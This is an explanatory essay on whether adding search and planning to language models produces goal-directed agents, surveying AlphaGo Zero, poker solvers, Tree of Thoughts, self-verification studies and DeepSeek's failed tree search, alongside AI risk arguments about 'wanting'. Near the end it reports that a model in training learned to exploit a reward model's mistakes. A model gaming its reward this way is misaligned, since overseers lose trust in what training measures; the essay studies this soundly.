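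In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares makes the related argument that an AI able to complete long tasks in a world full of surprises must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way, and that this behaviour is all he means by "wanting". Alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a user could ask a model, at each step, which action would best achieve X. If a different prompt makes the model work toward Y just as well, then the user controls what it "wants", while the usual arguments about AI risk assume that nobody does. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans very well but does nothing to stop someone from flipping over the board.

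One reply in the same discussion is to treat the model and the loop that prompts it as one system. The model alone may have no lasting preferences about the world, but if the loop keeps prompting it for the next step toward X, the system behaves as if it wanted X. This supports the view that the combined system has a property the model lacks, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano, because the user can still edit the prompt. Herd's later post *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* completes the answer by adding that an agent's goals can also come from the human-written text in its training data, later training with rewards, and conclusions it reaches while reasoning. Changing the prompt leaves the first two in place. Herd added that language models had so far mostly followed their prompts.

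### Where the steering already was

Max H says that most of the agency in a language model agent comes from the glue code, but also that the pruning heuristic does most of the problem-solving in the proposed design, because its task is essentially to plan a course of action that leads to a high score. These claims are hard to reconcile. Herd counts any part that searches ahead or breaks goals into subgoals as a steering subsystem. A good pruning heuristic does both, so by that definition it is already a steering subsystem before anyone writes the glue code.

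Max H anticipates this objection and replies that the heuristic needn't be agentic, just as a person isn't being agentic when they list ten plans at someone's request. That is true in the sense that P doesn't act on its own plans. Without the glue code, the system would print a list of plans and stop. But the system also needs P, because a rule that returned every action would bring the six-step search back to 15.6 billion states. One person can write the glue code in an afternoon, but P has to be a very capable trained model. The pseudocode makes this difference easy to overlook, because three of its lines fetch W, E and P from an imaginary AI company.

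This exposes a gap in the argument, which uses "steering" in two senses. Steering takes little effort to add if the word means the glue, but most of the gain comes from the planner. Combining the effort of adding one with the gain from the other doesn't show what developers will do.

The best way to repair the argument is to suppose that ordinary training produces the planner as a by-product. A developer who already has a language model that plans well then only has to connect it to the rest of the system, so the cost is low and the gain may still be large. But the first premise must then change from saying that the model lacks steering altogether to saying that it lacks a way to carry out its plans. Herd partly conceded this in 2023, noting that language models break problems down "remarkably well" when prompted. In *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents*, Herd writes that a highly capable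 model can become a useful agent with no more added steering than a repeated one-sentence prompt to keep pursuing a goal with certain tools.

A theorem gives some idea of how much a good planner must already contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that receives a goal and picks actions, much as P does. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the policy must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. They prove that anyone who can observe its choices can work out the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

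√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.08.

The proof works by offering the policy a series of bets. Suppose each click on a link on a shop's website leads to a pump that is in stock with unknown probability p. The policy must click the link 50 times, and it chooses in advance whether to aim for finding the pump in stock at most 10 times or more than 10 times. A competent policy chooses the more likely result. The experimenter then raises the threshold from 10 to 11, 12 and so on until the policy changes its choice. The threshold at that point, divided by 50, is close to p. A policy that chooses well in such cases must therefore contain information about p in some form.

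Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from the choices of a policy that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action. So a pruning heuristic that keeps whatever looks best one step ahead may need no world model, but one that can plan must have something equivalent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of policies in general. Max H had also suspected that P might need a coarse version of W inside it. In the dishwasher example, this means that if P drops the support desk because its own picture of support desks is outdated, a better W can't bring that option back.

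The original proof assumed that the policy observes the full state of its surroundings and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the result for random choices requires δ to be below one half. The world in these proofs still has finitely many states and fixed rules, so it doesn't describe the internet well. The theorem shows only that the policy's choices reveal the information a search would need, not that the policy searches ahead. The goal also always comes from outside. The theorem supports the objection as far as W is concerned, since a good planner already has most of what W adds. The glue still makes a smaller but real contribution by supplying the goal at every step and carrying out the result.

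### Starting from human-level parts

Max H assumes that the world modeler and the pruning heuristic do their tasks at least as well and as fast as a person. This assumption lets the design avoid the failures of AutoGPT, whose model couldn't plan that well, but it also makes part of the conclusion trivial. Max H counts a person with an internet-connected computer as a fairly powerful steering system, since the person can take a remote job and hire others with the wages. Joining parts that predict, plan and judge as well as a person should produce something about as capable as that person. The assumption therefore already includes human-level steering, and only capability beyond that level can be attributed to the search.

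The system might outdo a person by following many plans at once, each with the care that a person gives to one. But prediction errors accumulate. If W is right about each step 95% of the time, it is right about all of a 20-step plan only 36% of the time. The search also tends to select plans that W overrates. In the dishwasher example, the weaker world modeler overrated one plan by 30 points, and the system chose that plan because of the error. To address these errors, Max H proposes performing actions and observing the results, which brings back real costs and delays and gives people a chance to notice what the system is doing.

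The strongest reply on Max H's side is that the parts won't stay at human level. Someone will install the next version of the world modeler or the planner, and the same glue code will run a system that steers better than people do. How dangerous that would be depends on how far beyond human ability the seriously harmful plans are. Max H thinks they are only slightly out of reach and include new biotechnology, computer viruses and deception. Others think such plans would take far greater ability, and Max H suspects this may be the crux of the disagreement.

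## What search adds in games and in learned simulators

The hope that search would add a lot to a capable model came partly from board games. Max H borrowed from MuZero, and Herd pointed to AlphaZero. Engineers can switch off the search in such programs and measure the difference. Most of these measurements date from 2017 to 2021, before language model agents existed, but they are still some of the best-controlled evidence on what a planner adds.

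### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position s and returns a probability for every move, which is a guess at how good the move is, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. Older programs judged a position partly by playing it out to the end with fast, partly random moves, which gave Monte Carlo tree search its name, but AlphaGo Zero uses v instead.

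The tree grows through repeated simulations. Each one starts at the current position and moves down the tree, and at every position s it selects the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the PUCT formula. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move, N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have worked well so far, and U is higher for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

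Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three moves, and c = 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The next simulation follows move B. Move A has the better average, but the search has already tried it 80 times, while B's average comes from only 15 tries.

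Selection continues until the simulation reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The program then expands the tree by adding the moves available there, each with a count of zero and the network's probability as its P. The same network call returns v, the evaluation of the position. In the last step, backup, the program goes back along the path, adds 1 to each move's count and includes v in its average, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the new position has a value of −0.87 for the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average falls from 0.25 to 0.18. B's total is now 0.36, so the next simulation follows A.

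When the time for the move runs out, the program at its strongest setting plays the most-visited move. All of Max H's components have counterparts here. The rules of Go are the world modeler, v is the evaluation function, and the network's move probabilities are the pruning heuristic.

### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues also entered the network by itself in a tournament, where it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. Only differences between Elo ratings matter, and a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. For a gap of d points, the standard formula gives the weaker player a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). The gap here is 2,130 points, so the network alone would be expected to win about one in 211,000 games against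 the full program.

This extreme figure is extrapolated from the formula, but the other ratings also show how large the gap is. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, was rated 3,739. Adding search took the network from slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan to far stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

This comparison is close to a fair test of an added planner, because both players had the same weights and only one had the search. The player with search used more computation, making thousands of network calls per move while the network alone made one. But a network that gives much the same answer every time gains little from extra calls unless something like a search organises them.

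The search also helped train the network. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, and training then moved the network's move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts and its value estimate closer to the final result of the game. The better network made the search stronger, and the cycle continued for about 40 days and 29 million games. The network's rating of 3,055 therefore already reflects a great deal of earlier search. Search still added 2,130 points after training that was designed to absorb it, which weakens the objection that training absorbs the work of an added planner.

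Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training compute can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the size of the search on the largest board from 1 to 512 positions. With ten times as much training compute, a model could reach the same strength while searching about 15 times fewer positions per move, for example 10 instead of 150.

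This surprised Jones, who had assumed that search took much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across every position that might come up. The trade favours training in a system that makes many decisions, because training is done once and search is repeated on every move. Hex on a 9×9 board is also small enough for these programs to play perfectly, which limits what search can add, whereas Go programs in 2017 were still far from perfect play.

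*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested search on a 13×13 Hex board. Search greatly improved a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which won between 81.1% and 99.6% of its games against the same policy without search. But a rule-based policy beat it every time, both when neither policy searched and when both did.

### Poker and hidden information

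Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards. For years, the developers of poker programs mostly computed a strategy in advance and looked it up during play. Noam Brown, who built such programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, recalls in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) that the annual computer poker contest became a competition to scale up these strategies. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet).

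Its successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, a match Brown also describes in the talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) attributes the breakthrough to a form of search in which the program repeatedly recalculated its strategy in finer detail for the part of the game it had reached.

Two years of other work separated the programs, so the matches don't show how much of the improvement came from search. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, isolated it in smaller versions of poker. They first computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical by putting them in the same bucket. They then measured exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win against the strategy than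 against perfect play. The table gives it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower is better:

| Buckets | Blueprint alone | Blueprint with search |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

Making the blueprint a hundred times finer halved its exploitability. Adding search to the coarsest blueprint reduced it by a factor of six.

Search could also make things worse. In one of the other games, the simplest search method raised the exploitability of the finest blueprint from 41 to 397. This method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, and Brown and Sandholm use a coin toss to explain why that is risky. Player 1 sees how the coin landed and can either sell it or keep playing. Selling it earns Player 1 an average of 50 cents if it landed heads and loses an average of 50 cents if it landed tails. If Player 1 keeps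 playing, Player 2 guesses the side and wins a dollar from Player 1 if right or pays Player 1 a dollar if wrong.

Suppose that in the blueprint, Player 1 plays three quarters of the heads and half of the tails. Then 60% of the coins in play are heads, and a search that treats that share as fixed will always guess heads. Player 1 can exploit this by selling every head and playing every tail, which earns 75 cents a game on average. If Player 2 had guessed heads only a quarter of the time, Player 1 could have averaged no more than zero. Safer methods let the simulated opponent leave this part of the game and take what it could have won against the blueprint. If the values for that option are exact, the resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

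According to *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), a search that uses less computation and stops at a set depth was the key technique in Pluribus, the first superhuman program for no-limit hold'em with more than two players. But hold'em has little hidden information. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that an opponent can hold only 1,326 two-card hands. In Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces, there are close to 40 factorial possible arrangements, and the poker methods no longer work. An agent that deals with people and companies faces at least as much hidden information.

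### A language model that searches

All these programs used networks built for a single kind of game. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, joined search to a language model at DeepMind. They trained a network with 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Gemini, Google's language model, on games of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex written out as text. In a single call, the network can update the board after a move, list the legal moves with a winning chance for each, and name the best one. It can therefore serve as world model, evaluator and policy at once, with only the search code outside it. (In Hex, the search still needed a game engine for the rules.)

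In chess, the network had an estimated Elo rating of 2,923 without search. Its rating rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, 3,131 with 500, and 3,209 with 2,000. The total gain of 286 points corresponds to scoring about 84% against the version without search, counting draws as half. Schultz and colleagues warn that the absolute ratings are inexact because they tied the scale to fast games, which the searching version is too slow to play.

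The gain is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, although ratings from different games aren't strictly comparable. One likely reason is that the network learned to estimate winning chances from Stockfish, which searches, so its first guess already reflected a lot of search. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier chess networks that learned in the same way from 10 million games. The one in Schultz and colleagues' tournament scored 2,926 without a tree search.

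Schultz and colleagues also moved the search inside the model. They trained it further on search trees written out as text, so that it could explore several moves, compare the results and choose one in a single call. Playing strength rose with the length of the text. In one position the model at first preferred a losing or drawing move, then looked one step further along its three best lines and found the only winning move. This model, however, had learned to search from well-made trees. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the trees that language models write while reasoning about a game, and found that their final choices depended mostly on the positions one move ahead and little on the deeper branches they had written out.

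Of the results from games, these come closest to testing Herd's claim, and they partly support it. Search quickly made a language model stronger without changing its weights. But this model can't hold a conversation, and it learned its judgments from a chess engine. A search over ordinary text needs a good value function, and Schultz and colleagues say that how to design one for general conversation is still an open question.

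### Why games suit search

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge AlphaGo Zero had from the start. The most important item is perfect knowledge of the rules. The program can work out exactly which moves are legal and what position follows from each. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves at the latest, and a fixed rule then determines the winner. The search therefore represents the board accurately at any depth, and every finished game gives a correct result for training v.

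Mistakes during the search also do no harm because only the chosen move is played on the real board, as *V-VLAPS* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, points out.

An agent ordering a dishwasher pump has none of this. Nobody can write down the rules that determine what a shop's website will do next. The task has no natural end point, and it may not be clear whether the agent bought the right pump until someone installs it.

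### Learning the simulator

A system that isn't given the rules can try to learn them. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), does this with a network that turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. For any action, the network predicts the next hidden state, the reward, the value and the likely good moves, and the tree search runs on these predictions. The hidden state only has to capture what matters for planning, so it doesn't need to reproduce the picture on the screen. MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi without having the rules during its search, and it set a new record on a collection of Atari video games. It still learned from real games, which followed the actual rules and gave it as much data as it needed to correct its predictions.

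Dreamer trains its policy on sequences of events generated by a learned simulator, or world model, and the finished policy then acts without looking ahead. In Herd's terms, this is the weakest kind of steering. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, a task that takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first to do it purely from recorded play, with no practice in the game. A world model can therefore add a lot of capability without any planner in the finished system.

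Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted to keep the planner. In his 2022 design, a world model predicts the result of a sequence of actions, a cost module scores how undesirable that result is, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest score. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tried a simple version of this on robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a scene. Like MuZero, it predicts a summary of the scene rather than every pixel. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how that summary changes when the arm moves.

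The user gives the robot a picture of the goal. If z is the summary of the current camera image, s the position of the arm and z_g the summary of the goal picture, the cost of a sequence of actions is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

P is the prediction after T actions, and the double bars mean the sum of the differences between the two summaries, number by number. To make this sum small, the software samples 800 candidate actions, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and starts again.

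In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the robot picked up a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that acts without planning, moved the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10% after training on the same collection of robot data. Octo is a different network with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planner, and each figure comes from only 20 attempts. Planning took 16 seconds per action. With a larger model that predicts video, planning took four minutes per action, and the robot never moved either object.

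Brown doubts that a separate world model is necessary. In the Latent Space interview, he said that language models develop one implicitly and that it improves as they grow. If so, LeCun's separate parts would be redundant in a large enough model, though adding search might still help.

### How prediction errors accumulate

A learned simulator's errors compound because each prediction builds on the one before. At 95% accuracy per step, it has only a 36% chance of predicting a 20-step plan correctly. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 99.5% accuracy per step. Schultz and colleagues' network updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time, even on random positions unlike any real game, but few settings outside games are as regular as chess.

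These figures are correct if errors are independent and any single one ruins the prediction. But some errors are harmless, such as getting the colour of a web page wrong. Others make the next error more likely, because the model has to predict from a situation that could never occur and that its training data didn't cover. Assran and colleagues found that their model's predictions became less accurate further ahead. They reduced the problem by also training the network on its own two-step predictions, and by planning only a short distance ahead.

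Replanning after each observation helps more. A system that checks the result of each action can base its next prediction on what actually happened. Suppose each action fails with probability 0.05 and a failure leaves things as they were. The system detects the failure and tries again, so it finishes a 20-step task in about 21 actions on average (20 / 0.95). Failures therefore add about one action instead of ruining the whole plan. The plain agent loop has the same advantage.

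Replanning can't undo an action such as placing an order or dropping a cup. It also helps little when the right first step depends on something many steps later. To move a cup, a robot has to reach for it first, which may take the arm further from its position in the picture of the finished task. A planner that looks one action ahead would score this as a step in the wrong direction. Assran and colleagues solved the problem by giving the robot two extra pictures as subgoals, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and switching from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. People chose these subgoals, and the robot planned the actions to reach them.

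## Search added to language models, and the need for a reliable judge

A search in Go or chess can use a fixed rule to determine who has won. In 2023, researchers began to run similar searches over a language model's partial answers to ordinary questions, which often have no such rule. In most of these systems, the model had to judge its own work.

### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best-known methods and tested it mainly on the Game of 24. In this game, a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

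The method splits the game into three steps, each of which combines two numbers into one. The software first prompts GPT-4 to propose several opening steps, which might include 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13. It then prompts GPT-4 three times to rate each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". No calculation with 10, 13 and 13 gives 24, so a good evaluator will rate that set "impossible". The software keeps the five best sets and has GPT-4 propose the next step from each and rate the results. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the game.

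Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. It solved 4% of them when it wrote out its working in a single attempt. With the search it solved 74%, or 45% when the software kept only the best set at each step. About 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first three words, such as "4 + 9", because the model could not go back.

Some of the gain came from making more attempts. A hundred separate attempts used slightly more generated text than one search, and at least one of them was right in 49% of the games. Scoring 49% this way would require a judge that could always spot the right answer. The tree search reached 74% with GPT-4 rating its own steps, so organising the attempts also helped a good deal.

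Yao and colleagues also swapped in the weaker GPT-3.5 for one role at a time. The success rate fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator, and to 31% when it proposed the steps. In this game the proposals mattered more than the ratings, probably because it is fairly easy to judge what two or three small numbers can make.

### The same puzzles without an added search

The Game of 24 fits Herd's description of a toy problem designed to break into parts. It always takes three steps, and a player needs only the numbers left after each step to continue. On grade-school maths problems, where GPT-4 already did well, the same kind of search raised its score only from 86% to 90%.

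Reasoning models later reached similar scores on the game without external search software. *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI chat model, scored 14% with step-by-step reasoning and 62% with Tree of Thoughts. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, scored 73% and 77% from a plain prompt, so training had improved the score at least as much as the added search had.

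These models may still search in the text they write before answering. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* compares GPT-OSS-120B at two settings for how long it reasons about a board game. The longer setting produced larger search trees and more wins with the same weights.

Scores on the Game of 24 depend heavily on which games the testers choose. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of an easier set and 65% of a harder one, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 85% to 22%. Training on the game may also explain part of a good score, since the Chinese company DeepSeek included it in the training data for its reasoning model R1. Harder puzzles show the trend better. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses logic puzzles whose solutions a program can check. GPT-4o and o1 solved almost none of them, o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and Claude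 Opus 4.6 solved 27% about a year later.

Search methods have also kept improving. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the Game of 24 while using less text than Tree of Thoughts. But a developer with a reasoning model now has much less need to add search for this kind of puzzle.

### Searching while acting

Tree of Thoughts searches over a model's own reasoning without learning anything from the outside world. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines the ReAct loop with the Monte Carlo tree search used in AlphaGo Zero. At each point, the model proposes five actions, and the software carries them all out and records what happens. The model then scores each result, and actions it proposed more than once get a bonus. When an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the software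 includes that note in later prompts.

With GPT-3.5, this search roughly doubled the plain loop's score on HotPotQA, from 32% to 63%. Taking the best of 250 separate runs gave only 42%. Without the model's scores, the search fell to 37%, so most of its advantage depended on those scores. The test was also easier than real use because the system received feedback on whether each final answer was correct, which a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't provide.

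On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, the search raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 92.7%. It used tests that the model had written, without access to the official ones. But Reflexion, a simpler method that retries after reading feedback and has no tree, reached 91.0%, so the tree search solved about three more tasks.

The search also needs to be able to undo its actions. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy when the state is only text, because the software can paste in an earlier version. It was also possible in the simulated shop WebShop, though orders in a real shop are much harder to undo. In WebShop, the search bought the right product 38% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of 30 plain runs.

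### Why the evaluator decides the outcome

A short calculation shows how much any such system depends on its evaluator. Suppose a share p of the model's candidate answers is right. A verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Out of all candidates, the share that is both right and accepted is pt, and the share that is both wrong and accepted is (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

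pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate answers to a hard problem are right, so p = 0.1. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1) will accept 90 of each, so an accepted answer is right only 50% of the time. Lowering f to 0.01 cuts the accepted wrong answers to 9 and raises that figure to 91%. Raising t to 1 while leaving f at 0.1 raises it to just 53%.

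The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If only 1% of candidates are right, then even with the better verifier (f = 0.01), only about 48% of accepted answers are right again. Generating more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but doesn't improve that percentage, because the proportion of right to wrong candidates stays the same. With an exact verifier (t = 1 and f = 0), every extra attempt is another chance to find a right answer, with no risk of accepting a wrong one.

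A tree search also relies on its evaluator at every step. If the search never returns to branches it has dropped, a single mistake can lose the right one for good. Yao and colleagues observed this with small crosswords, where GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda".

### Models that check their own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured these error rates for GPT-4. On the Game of 24, it judged 87% of proposed answers correctly, accepting 79.3% of the right ones and 10.4% of the wrong ones. GPT-4's first answer was right in only 5% of the games in their test. With p = 0.05, the formula gives 29% as the share of accepted answers that are right, so a verifier that is right 87% of the time could still accept mostly wrong answers.

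The researchers then had GPT-4 answer, criticise its answer and try again for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with having an ordinary program check each answer exactly. In one version, GPT-4 received the first error the program found. In another, GPT-4 got the original question again each time, with no feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, first error reported | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts | Exact checker, 25 fresh attempts |
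|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about restacking blocks, and the disguised version gives the actions and objects misleading names.

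Checking its own answers made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks. Graph colouring was the worst case, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones, so it was more likely to accept a wrong colouring than a correct one. Self-checking improved its results on Blocksworld, which shows that the method can work when the model is good enough at it.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a sound checker. The table mostly supports them, but with 15 attempts each, feedback beat fresh attempts by 10 points on the Game of 24 and by 19 on Blocksworld. They argue for fresh attempts partly because of cost, since the prompt doesn't grow with every failure and the same money buys more tries.

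The checker helps only if the model sometimes proposes a right answer. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving any Game of 24 puzzle on each attempt, it would solve 72% of the puzzles within 25 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁵). It actually solved 42%, which suggests its chance of success was close to zero on many puzzles.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned these findings into a design in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of outside critics examines it. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget, and others can comment on style. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the plan passes every hard check. People help build the critics once for each kind of problem, so they don't have to correct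 every plan.

With an exact plan checker and up to 15 rounds, this approach raised performance on Blocksworld from about 35% for GPT-4 alone to 82%. It reached 70% on a delivery-planning task but only about 10% on disguised Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed a workable plan. Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that Tree of Thoughts is really a search. They think the tree is mostly a way to vary the prompts, and that any guarantee comes from checking the arithmetic.

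Within months, the first half of their title looked outdated. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems by itself. Later results gave more support to the argument for outside checkers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, beat o1 in one domain when it ran in a loop with a verifier. It reached 97% for a total of $2.48, and the verifier had confirmed every answer it gave.

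### Tree search compared with picking the best answer

An evaluator can be useful without tree search, by picking the best of several complete answers, which is called re-ranking. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested when tree search does better by keeping the model the same and changing only the evaluator and the planning method. The model, a fairly small open code-writing model called CodeLlama-13B, had to answer questions by writing database queries and solve maths problems by writing short programs.

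The researchers first built an artificial evaluator with access to the right answers, then reversed some of its scores. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking. At about 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking. With a perfect evaluator on Spider, one of the two sets of database questions, tree search reached 76.2% and re-ranking 71.0%.

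The language models of the time weren't that accurate. Given a right query and a wrong one, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right one about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 94% on the maths problems, but Chen and colleagues used the less expensive GPT-3.5 for the full tests.

Running the candidate queries helped far more than switching models. Chen and colleagues examined mistakes made by one evaluator and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that wouldn't run. They therefore discarded any query that crashed and showed the evaluator what the others returned. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on Spider from 67% to 90%.

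Even with the best improved evaluator, tree search scored 67.5% on Spider, while re-ranking scored 70.3%, close to its limit of 71.0%. Tree search was also slower. On Bird, the harder of the two sets of database questions, it took about 266 seconds per question, compared with about 16 for re-ranking. Evaluator errors caused at least half of the tree search failures on questions that re-ranking got right. Once the evaluator gave a high score to a wrong partial query, the search stayed on that branch and hardly explored any others.

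The 90% threshold comes from one small model and two kinds of task, so it isn't a general law. But *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. On Blocksworld, GPT-4o solved 41.5% of problems by voting among five answers and 12.4% with Tree of Thoughts. A small Llama model showed the opposite, rising from 4.5% with voting to 46.8% with a Monte Carlo tree search that also used the model to predict the result of each move. Blocksworld has simple rules, and good predictions make it much easier to tell whether a move helps. With a plain prompt, o1 solved 99.2%.

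More recent work hasn't settled how much the tree itself contributes. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem that AlphaZero-style search over text can fail to improve with a larger budget, and proposes a different way to divide the budget among branches. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and called for a standard way to report computation, so that readers can compare methods fairly.

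### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1, aiming to repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists this among the team's unsuccessful attempts. One difficulty was that a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, while a chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves. Limiting how far the search could branch made it tractable but could leave it stuck with a mediocre answer.

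The other difficulty was the evaluator. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind R1, describes the value model as too hard to train. Without reliable scores for partial answers, the search couldn't produce better examples for the model to learn from, so the cycle of improvement never started.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution during training. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a step is correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The team instead rewarded R1-Zero, an early version of R1, mainly for final answers that simple rules could check reliably.

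The team added that its failures don't show that these methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put Monte Carlo tree search back into training, again on problems with checkable answers. Taking the most common of 64 answers also raised R1's score on a 2024 mathematics competition to 86.7%, from 79.8% for a single attempt. At least one of the 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect verifier would have scored about three points higher than the vote. The same kind of vote raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

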